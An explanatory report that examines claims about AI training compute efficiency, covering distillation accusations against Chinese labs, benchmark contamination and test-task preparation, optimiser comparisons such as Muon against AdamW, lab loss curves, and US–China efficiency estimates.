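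Ho cites Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a saving across many benchmarks. It outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Because the models were the same size, it also used a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so Ho treats 6-fold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed there. Distillation could save more in other projects, as it did for R1's students on MATH.

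Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably can't close it. If distillation makes a follower's compute three to five times as effective, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be short by a factor of 2 to 3.3. Leading labs could widen the gap again by keeping their strongest models private. Followers also need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well in many settings, because copied answers can't replace all of the trial and error.

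The amount of text is unlikely to be what limits distillation. The models distilled from R1 needed 4.3 billion tokens, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from interactions with Anthropic's Claude. The most disputed question about distillation is how much Chinese developers have relied on American models.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the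 core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure for V3 misleading because it omits the "true cost" of data obtained through distillation. The figure covers only chip time for V3's training. Their account of DeepSeek doesn't estimate that cost, so how much the omission matters depends on what they mean by "true cost".

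If they mean the price of the text, the correction is probably small. At OpenAI's price for o1 output, $60 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $600,000, or 11% of DeepSeek's figure. The correction could be very large if they instead mean a share of what it cost to develop the American models. Adding all of GPT-4o's estimated training compute to V3's would make the total 4 to 16 times larger. But millions of customers also paid to use GPT-4o, so counting all of its compute toward V3 would make little sense.

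The advisory's dates don't fit the original V3 and R1 either. The agencies list 12 American models that they believe DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after DeepSeek released both models. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. However, the $5.6 million figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek finished eight months before GPT-5 came out, so data from GPT-5 can't have reduced that cost.

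China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst who credits Chinese labs with finding much more efficient ways to compute attention. A lab can improve its architecture and also train on a rival's outputs, so the analyst's explanation and the accusations could both be true. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar US accusations made in the spring and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

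Several earlier reports support the general accusation. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. These accounts come from competitors and from a government in a technological rivalry with China, but the American companies also have the usage records that would show such activity.

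DeepSeek has admitted only to indirect exposure to the output of OpenAI's models. It says in the R1 paper that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. But it also found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which V3's base model may have learned from. Any developer, American or Chinese, that trains on recent web pages probably benefits somewhat in the same way.

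It is certain that distillation works and that DeepSeek used it to train smaller models on R1's outputs. There is reasonable evidence that some Chinese companies collected large amounts of text from American models, but how much this improved their models is unknown. The agencies' account of DeepSeek gives no token count, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the disputed data.

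In a memo reported by Axios in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that developers who depend on distillation should have little confidence in their models as American companies get better at blocking it. Better blocking may affect future models, but it would not make existing ones less capable.

The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique but complain that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use. Permission makes no difference to measured efficiency, because the student's total leaves out the teacher's compute either way. A company's total compute includes the teacher's training if it distils its own model, as OpenAI did for its mini models, but not if it distils a competitor's model, whose training it never had to pay for.

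### Giving every model the same preparation

Training data that resembles the test can also make a model look efficient. A developer might add practice questions to the pretraining data, or choose the dataset that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither practice requires the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

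They measured its effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All of them had published token counts, so the rule of thumb gave their training compute. The researchers compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

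A is accuracy, C is training compute, and r is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold c, models do no better than chance, and above it accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

The lead was 7.3 percentage points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this, the lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

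The older models gained most from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on something similar. To check this, the researchers trained some copies of only the older models on the practice material for one pass. These copies then scored higher than the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead. After both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

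Changing the test format had a similar effect. In the usual version of HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, newer models led by only about 1 point. When the same material was presented as multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, their lead grew to 11 points. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions. Memorised test questions would not explain the larger lead, because the content was the same in both versions.

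Meta's Llama 2 models can be used to convert differences in MMLU score into differences in compute. The 70-billion-parameter version used ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter version and scored about 24 points higher. At that rate, the newer models' 7.3-point lead looks like a twofold efficiency advantage, and the remaining 0.5 points like an advantage of about 5%. A 30% advantage would correspond to only 2.7 points. One pass through the multiple-choice practice added 8.6 points, as much as multiplying compute by 2.3, and took just 30 million tokens, compared with the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2.

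Differences in test preparation can also make one developer look better than another. Before the models had equal preparation, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia research models did no better than chance on MMLU. Alibaba had included instruction data in its pretraining, and Pythia's training data probably contained very little of it. After equal preparation, all three families scored about the same at equal compute.

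Training recipes still appear to have improved. Many of the newer models were small and had trained on far more text than is optimal for their compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B for similar compute. Training on so much text made the similar Llama 3.1 8B look two to five times less efficient than a compute-optimal model, so something in the newer recipe must have made up for that loss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues first released their work in July 2024, before the first reasoning models, so the share due to preparation may be different today.

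Later work in 2025 applied equal preparation to many more benchmarks and found that they then agreed much better about which models were best.

### Near-copies of test questions

In 2026, another group of researchers looked for test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, the model that outperformed its rivals with a sixth of the tokens. Developers usually remove copies of test questions by searching for matching strings of words, but this misses reworded questions. The researchers searched by meaning, in a 1% sample of the pretraining data and in all of the fine-tuning data. They found at least one near-copy for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of 70% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles.

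To see how much such copies help, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its score rose from 66% to about 86%, both on those questions and on the other half. Its score on a closely related task, a different test of detective stories, stayed at about 28% to 30%, so the improvement on MuSR did not noticeably carry over.

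The effect varied. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, while rewritten MBPP problems also improved performance on a different programming test. The experiments involved some distillation too, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from. Still, to anyone who saw only the MuSR result, a 20-point gain from a few hundred examples would look like a large saving in compute.

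### Last year's exam and this year's

Evaluators can avoid the problem by using questions written after a model was trained. An analysis from November 2025 compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Human contestants did about 4% better in 2025, so the newer exam was probably not harder. The models' scores fell by an average of 21% for the seven Chinese models and 10% for the 12 Western models. In percentage points, the average falls were 13.7 and 4.5.

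The gap is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value was 0.09, so a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time if the two groups did not differ. AIME has only 30 questions a year, and models within each group varied widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B lost 2% of its score, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost 21%. GPT-4o fell from 15 points to 6, a 60% loss that accounts for nearly half of the Western models' average loss. Without GPT-4o, that average would have been only 6%.

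Two other groups had tested different sets of models on both exams. One found losses of 19% for Chinese models and 16% for Western ones, and the other found 11% for both. The analyst gave these results little weight because many of the models tested were weak. But a gap that depends so much on the choice of models is poor evidence about Chinese labs in general.

The 2025 exam wasn't necessarily new to every model either. Some may have finished training after its questions appeared in February 2025, and similar problems were already online. Both would make the losses look smaller than they should. A loss alone also doesn't show whether the cause was leaked questions, narrow practice or a recipe that generalises less well.

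The choice of exam can reverse the ranking of individual models. MiniMax-M1 scored 84.7% on the 2024 exam, 10 points more than a version of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024. On the 2025 exam it scored 61%, 10 points less than o1. An efficiency estimate based on the 2024 exam would have credited MiniMax-M1 with a lead it didn't have on the 2025 exam.

### Is better data real efficiency?

There is a good case for counting better training data as a gain in compute efficiency. The compute-efficiency factor compares whole training recipes, and data is part of a recipe. If a developer removes junk from its web text and needs half as much compute to train an equally good model, it has saved chips and electricity. If Ho is right that much of the progress usually called algorithmic came from better data, leaving data out could ignore the main source of progress. Training for a particular task can also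 be useful, since a customer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems has no reason to object that it trained on mathematics problems.

One objection is that some of the savings are only transfers. Distillation moves compute to the teacher's total, and human-written data moves part of the cost from chips to people. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. FLOP counts leave out this spending, so a lab that spends heavily on experts can look more efficient than one that spends the same money on chips. And if the data mainly teaches a model to handle one test, as in the MuSR experiment, the saving disappears on other tasks.

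Whether a gain from training data counts as efficiency depends on the kind of data. Filtering and better selection count if the gain also appears on new tasks. Distillation saves compute for a developer trying to catch up, but it doesn't show that the developer could have reached the same capability first with that amount of compute. Gains from practice on a test's format are best removed before comparing two labs, because any competitor can add them with almost no effort.

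To remove the advantage a model gets from earlier training on test-like questions, evaluators have to give both models the same fine-tuning. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models. Closed labs either don't allow fine-tuning of their best models or allow it only through their own services, and they don't disclose how much test-like training a model has already had. For those models, outsiders have to rely on new questions, which are useful only until developers next collect training data.

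## Efficiency gains measured inside a single lab

A lab that runs both sides of a comparison can hold the data, code and hardware fixed, and it knows exactly how much compute it used. This lets researchers detect efficiency gains of a few percent. They still disagree about particular gains, because the measured gain depends on how carefully they tune each training recipe and on the size of the models. For Muon, a training method that many developers have adopted since 2025, published estimates range from about 10% to twofold.

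### How a controlled test works

Researchers train models of several sizes with both the old recipe and the new one, using the same data, tokenizer and test text. They tune each recipe's settings separately and then compare the two scaling curves.

Efficiency gains produce small differences in loss. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fitted a curve to a standard training recipe and found that loss is proportional to C^(−0.054), where C is training compute. On that curve, a recipe that is 30% more efficient would lower a loss of 2.4 by only 0.034. A controlled test can easily detect a difference of that size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) accepted a change of settings if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, which corresponds to about 2% more compute on Moonshot's curve.

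Poor tuning can easily produce a false gain of tens of percent. Every recipe has settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update to its weights. In one example from Wen and colleagues, halving the batch size and doubling the period over which the learning rate rises cut the loss of a standard recipe from 3.298 to 3.263. On Moonshot's curve, that reduction is equivalent to using about 1.2 times the compute. A team that tuned only its new recipe could mistake this for a 20% improvement in the recipe itself.

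Researchers can also test whole training recipes this way. Patel and Han combined datasets and model designs from different years and trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The gain from model design averages about 24% a year. At that scale, a single design change that saves 25% of the compute would improve efficiency more than an average year of progress in model design.

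### Moonshot's twofold claim for Muon

Muon is an optimiser that treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix, whereas the usual optimiser, AdamW, scales its adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon takes a running average of recent adjustments calculated from the training data. This average can be written as U × Σ × V^T, where Σ contains the strength of each direction of change. Muon replaces it with approximately U × V^T, which gives every direction the same strength, so that a few dominant directions don't make up most of each update.

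Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested it at Moonshot on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best settings for AdamW and then used the same settings for Muon, after rescaling Muon's adjustments to a similar size. They fitted these curves:

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

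The losses make sense only if C is in units of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or one day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. Liu and colleagues concluded that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, an efficiency factor of 1.9.

AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives

M = 2.09 × C^(−0.037)

The factor is about 2.2 for the smallest run and 2.0 for the largest. At the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, it would be only 1.4. Liu and colleagues published the exponents to three decimal places, so rounding alone could put that last figure anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

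They also trained a larger pair of models that differed only in the optimiser. Both were mixtures of experts with 2.24 billion active parameters, and each had processed 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, when Liu and colleagues compared them:

| Benchmark | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 45.3% | 43.2% |
| MATH | 16.1% | 19.8% |
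| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3% | 37.2% |

Muon was ahead on 10 of the 11 reported benchmarks, but by very different amounts. On MMLU-Pro, its lead is equivalent to about 1.3 times the compute, based on the slope from the study of 809 models, which is well short of twofold. Its lead on HumanEval looks much more impressive, but it amounts to 13 more problems solved out of only 164. Even with the same data and code, benchmark scores give a poor estimate of the efficiency factor.

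### What happened when others retuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues suspected that many reported gains came from weak baselines. Papers had commonly claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and several had run AdamW with the settings from GPT-3's recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimisers.

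One study compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter to eight times as much. All the models had the same basic architecture and learned from the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics.

Tuning took up much of the work. For each optimiser, Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, tried a range of values, kept the best, and repeated this until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data. They then retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, which for Muon was just the learning rate, in six larger combinations. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted the best settings from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW at that size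 gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from the predicted settings.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size:

L = α × D^(−B) + β

D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants. If Muon reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needed 13 billion according to the curve, the speedup was 1.3. At a fixed model size, the ratio of tokens is also the ratio of FLOP under the rule of thumb.

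No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters and about 1.3 times as fast at the next two sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast, and its average benchmark score was 66.98%, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

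Liu and colleagues chose settings that suited AdamW and also used them for Muon, which should have helped AdamW, so unequal tuning doesn't obviously explain Moonshot's higher figure. But their search may have missed AdamW's best settings. They used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for their 545-million-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at 520 million parameters. The best learning rates could differ because the two groups' models had different shapes, but if they don't, Moonshot's baseline was weak despite the search.

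Another study, *Muon* (2025), supports Moonshot's result. It found that the Muon optimizer needed 48% to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. The study matched Muon's settings to AdamW's.

The prediction for 7 billion parameters deserves less weight than the measurements. Moonshot's larger pair of models used about 12 times as much compute as the biggest run by Wen and colleagues, and Muon was still ahead. However, Liu and colleagues compared those two models partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final level. Wen and colleagues found that optimisers can change rank during that last phase, so they compared only finished runs.

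*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) notes that recent large open models have converged on training with Muon, using several hundred tokens per active parameter. Most of the controlled tests used far fewer tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage grew with the amount of text, although two similar optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook it when there was a lot of text. The evidence supports a real gain for Muon, probably between 10% and twofold, but it is too inconsistent to give a single number for a frontier model.

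### Fewer FLOP or less time

An optimiser such as Muon can save FLOP without saving time. The rule of thumb for training compute leaves out Muon's extra matrix calculations, but the chips still have to do them. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared pairs of models trained from identical starting points. Muon did better in every main comparison with equal data. On language, though, AdamW did better when training time was equal, because a standard version of Muon took up more than half of that time.

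The overhead is much smaller in large, well-engineered runs. Liu and colleagues say that the optimiser typically adds 1% to 3% to the time taken by the rest of a training step. The same recipe can therefore be more efficient for one lab than for another, depending on the size of their models and the quality of their code.

AlgoPerf, a public competition, times how long training algorithms take to reach a set level of performance on several tasks with the same hardware. Entrants can change only the training algorithm, and the rules limit tuning so that an entrant can't win by tuning its own method harder than everyone else's. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analysed about 4,000 runs from the first competition and reported that Distributed Shampoo, which works on matrices as Muon does, won the division that allowed tuning.

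The organisers described the winner as about 28% faster than their baseline. This could mean that training took 28% less time, making the winner 1.39 times as fast, or that it ran at 1.28 times the speed, cutting training time by only 22%. The winner of the division without tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW, was about 10% faster than the tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed.

The first competition had no task like training the language models behind ChatGPT. The organisers added one for the next version, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. An entry that was effectively ordinary AdamW came second, so good tuning kept an old method competitive with newer ones.

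### A 25% gain from a new architecture

Changes to a model's architecture raise the same questions. In a normal Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer receives. Every earlier layer therefore has the same weight. In 2026 Moonshot introduced attention residuals, which let each layer weight the earlier outputs differently for each token. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the calculation as

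input to layer l = Σ α(l, i) × v(i)

Here v(i) is the output of earlier layer i, and the weights α add up to 1. During training, the model learns how to set them. Moonshot reportedly found that a model built this way matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with about 1.25 times the compute.

Keeping all the earlier outputs takes memory, so another version uses less by grouping the layers into blocks and storing one total for each finished block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes using this version with blocks of eight layers. A simple implementation of the full version would have tripled the memory needed for saved results.

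Attention residuals also slow the model down. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) found that they reduced tokens processed per second by 9.16% in a test on a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. The code was not fully optimised, so the slowdown could shrink. If that slowdown and the 1.25-fold gain applied to the same model, it would need 20% fewer FLOP but only about 12% less chip time, and a lab could truthfully advertise either figure.

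### OpenAI's record of its own loss

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models on the same test text, which let outsiders follow four years of one lab's pretraining. The models differ in data and design and used undisclosed amounts of compute, so the record is not a controlled test.

Efficiency can therefore improve greatly during a flat stretch on the record. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. That may be right about performance, but pretraining could still have become more efficient. If GPT-5.2 reached a similar loss with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, its pretraining would have been about ten times as efficient.

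Cotra and Denain analysed the record for the evaluation organisation METR and found that the sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, began in February 2026. Their fit excluded an unreleased internal model. Scaling laws would normally predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

Converting these rates into effective compute requires the slope of OpenAI's scaling curve, which is not public. If Moonshot's AdamW curve is a rough guide, ten times as much effective compute lowers a loss of 0.85 by about 0.10. The table also shows a flatter and a steeper slope:

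| Fall in loss per tenfold increase in effective compute | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 2.1-fold | 170-fold |
| 0.10 | 1.7-fold | 36-fold |
| 0.15 | 1.4-fold | 11-fold |

With any of these slopes, effective compute has grown much faster since early 2026. The fast period covers only about nine months, so the total growth is smaller than the yearly rates suggest. With the middle slope, effective compute grew about 15-fold over that period.

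Effective compute grows with both larger training runs and better training methods. If OpenAI used five times as much pretraining compute at the end of those nine months as at the start, better methods contributed a factor of 3. If it used 12 times as much, they contributed a factor of only about 1.25. Without compute figures, Cotra and Denain could not tell these cases apart.

The fast rate may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Spud, a model from around March 2026, would have combined two years of research, and OpenAI could then have used spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but criticises METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026, and would mean that the line since February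 mostly shows OpenAI catching up with what its methods and chips already allowed.

Some of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the bend, but also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

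Capability indices show no matching break. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a base model could improve sharply without a similar jump in the finished model's scores.

### Comparing one lab's loss with another's

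On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The two curves can't show which lab is ahead unless both labs tested their models on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. Code full of standard phrases, for example, gives a lower loss than a collection of novels, whichever lab trained the model.

Testing Anthropic's models on OpenAI's text would not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's models may have trained on similar code. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI's model gives the correct name a probability of 90%, while an otherwise equal rival gives it 30%. The rival's average loss is then higher by ln(3) ÷ 100, or 0.011. With the middle slope from the table, a 30% efficiency advantage would produce the same difference.

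A difference in tokenizers could have the same effect. If a model predicts the text equally well but its tokens are 1.3% longer on average, a loss of about 0.87 per token rises by 0.011.

杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki acknowledges direct comparison is difficult because labs use different test sets. Comparison is also difficult because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. Near that minimum, the same small reduction takes much more compute than it does at higher losses, so a lead of 0.01 on one text can represent a much larger compute advantage than the same lead on another.

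To judge which lab had the better base model, outsiders would need to score both models per character on the same text, which neither lab had trained on. They would also need both models' training compute and the slopes of the two scaling curves to judge which lab had the more efficient recipe.

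## Claims that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently than American ones

Comparing countries is harder than comparing labs because most national figures describe chip supplies rather than training runs. In May 2026 the newsletter Exponential View estimated that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Progress shared by labs in both countries explains some or all of that factor, depending on how fast training methods improve.

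### Reconstructing the 4 to 7

Azeem Azhar, who founded Exponential View, and Hannah Petrovic wrote the article after spending a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies. Every lab complained that it had too little compute. Huxiu's slightly shortened Chinese translation, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), gives the inputs.

In 2023 the United States had about three times as much AI compute as China, and by early 2026 it had nearly eight times as much. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier. Azhar and Petrovic assumed that half of China's compute serves users, and estimated that the rest matches what American labs had for training in mid-2023. They therefore describe China's compute as two to three years behind. Chinese models are much closer to American ones. DeepSeek estimates that they lag by three to six months, and CAISI,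 a US government centre that tests AI models, estimates eight months.

A short formula connects these numbers. Suppose American compute is now R times China's and passed China's current level T years ago, after growing at a steady rate. If a new Chinese model matches an American model from t years ago, the relevant comparison is with American compute at that earlier date:

factor = R^(1 − t/T)

With R = 8, the factor is 4.0 for a two-year compute lag and an eight-month capability lag, and 6.7 for a three-year compute lag and a three-month capability lag. These round to the two ends of the published range, so the original calculation was probably similar.

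The step that assigns half of China's compute to serving users is shaky. Azhar and Petrovic estimated that China processed about 9,000 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, or 300 trillion a day. The translation's editor noted that China's National Data Administration had reported only about 140 trillion a day for March. American labs also have many more users than they did in 2023, so subtracting China's user traffic doesn't necessarily change the ratio between the two countries' training compute.

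A bigger problem is that Azhar and Petrovic's baseline is a scaling law that assumes training efficiency stays roughly constant. Chinese labs in 2026 beat a prediction based on 2023 methods, but American labs would beat it too. The factor of 4 to 7 therefore includes the efficiency gains that labs in both countries made between 2023 and 2026.

### What a seven-month lag explains

A Chinese lab that matches a seven-month-old American model has had seven more months of progress to draw on. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, the Chinese lab should need 3.8 times less compute (10^(7/12)) than the American lab did, even if labs in both countries are equally good.

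Seven months is a reasonable estimate of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months on its capability index between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, gives six to nine months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only that Chinese models trail by "several months or more".

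With a seven-month lag and an eightfold compute gap, the formula gives a factor of 4.4 for a two-year compute lag and 5.3 for a three-year lag. The table divides these factors by the part that timing explains, using three of the yearly rates discussed earlier. The last column shows how far behind Chinese models would be if both countries used equally good methods and differed only in compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Explained by a seven-month lag | Chinese advantage left over | Expected lag with equal methods |
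|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 2.3 to 2.8 | 12 to 14 months |
| 10-fold | 3.8 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 7 to 8 months |
| 16-fold | 5.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | about 7 months |

Azhar and Petrovic expected a lag of at least two years because they held methods constant. If everyone's methods improve 10-fold a year, an eightfold compute gap predicts roughly the lag that Epoch AI observed. If they improve 3-fold a year, Chinese labs would have an efficiency advantage of more than twofold. Ho's 80% interval for the yearly rate is 2-fold to 50-fold. The low end would give Chinese labs an advantage of 3 to 3.6 times, and the high end would give American labs an advantage of about 2 times.

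This correction could also be too large. Some of the estimates that show the fastest gains in catch-up efficiency come partly from Chinese models, such as Scher's comparison of two Qwen models. If Chinese labs are responsible for much of the field's progress, treating that progress as shared hides their contribution. Azhar and Petrovic give the example of multi-head latent attention, a way of compressing the data that a model keeps in memory while it reads, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024. Moonshot adopted it within about a year, and Z.ai and Ant Group also used it in later models. But DeepSeek published the method, so American labs could adopt it as well.

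Distillation may also have helped Chinese labs catch up without better research of their own. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

Estimates of small efficiency differences depend heavily on which date is used for each model. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a 30% difference equals about six weeks of progress, but at 3-fold a year it equals nearly three months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic didn't launch the model until 7 April, 42 days later, which is enough time for a 30% efficiency gain at the 10-fold rate.

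### National chip supply and training compute

The 4 to 7 figure also assumes that a country with an eighth of the chips trains its models with an eighth of the compute. Estimates of the chip gap are fairly close together. Wang puts it at roughly sevenfold and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at ninefold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives tenfold. With a two-year compute lag and a seven-month capability lag, changing the gap from sevenfold to tenfold raises the efficiency factor from 4.0 to 5.1, an increase of nearly 30%, which matters when the efficiency difference being measured is small.

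Other measures of the gap give very different numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, even under aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production. This 20-fold gap leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or obtain illegally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia's high-performance chips.

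These ratios are of little use for judging individual models. The table compares four pairs of models released about two weeks apart, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the capability scores it published before it switched to a Bayesian method. The last column applies the formula for models with unequal compute, using 10 index points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Chinese model | American model | American compute ÷ Chinese compute | Chinese lead in index points | Efficiency of Chinese model relative to American |
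|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.65 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss-120b | 1.4 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | GPT-5 | 14 | −4.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Grok 4 | 104 | −2.2 | 63 |

The comparison with GPT-5 gives only weak support to Exponential View's range, because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute "Speculative" and its figure for Qwen3's "Likely". By those labels, the ratio between the two could be wrong by a factor of about 60 in either direction. The figure for Grok 4 is just as uncertain, and Ho suspects that xAI trained the model inefficiently. The compute figures in the first two rows are more certain, and those rows show much smaller differences. They are also limited evidence, because Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are open-weight models and may not represent the best American training methods.

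One reason for the mismatch is that final training runs take only a small share of a lab's research compute, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so a severe national shortage need not prevent a run of that size. But a shortage does limit how many experiments a lab can run and how many users it can serve. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than individual training runs.

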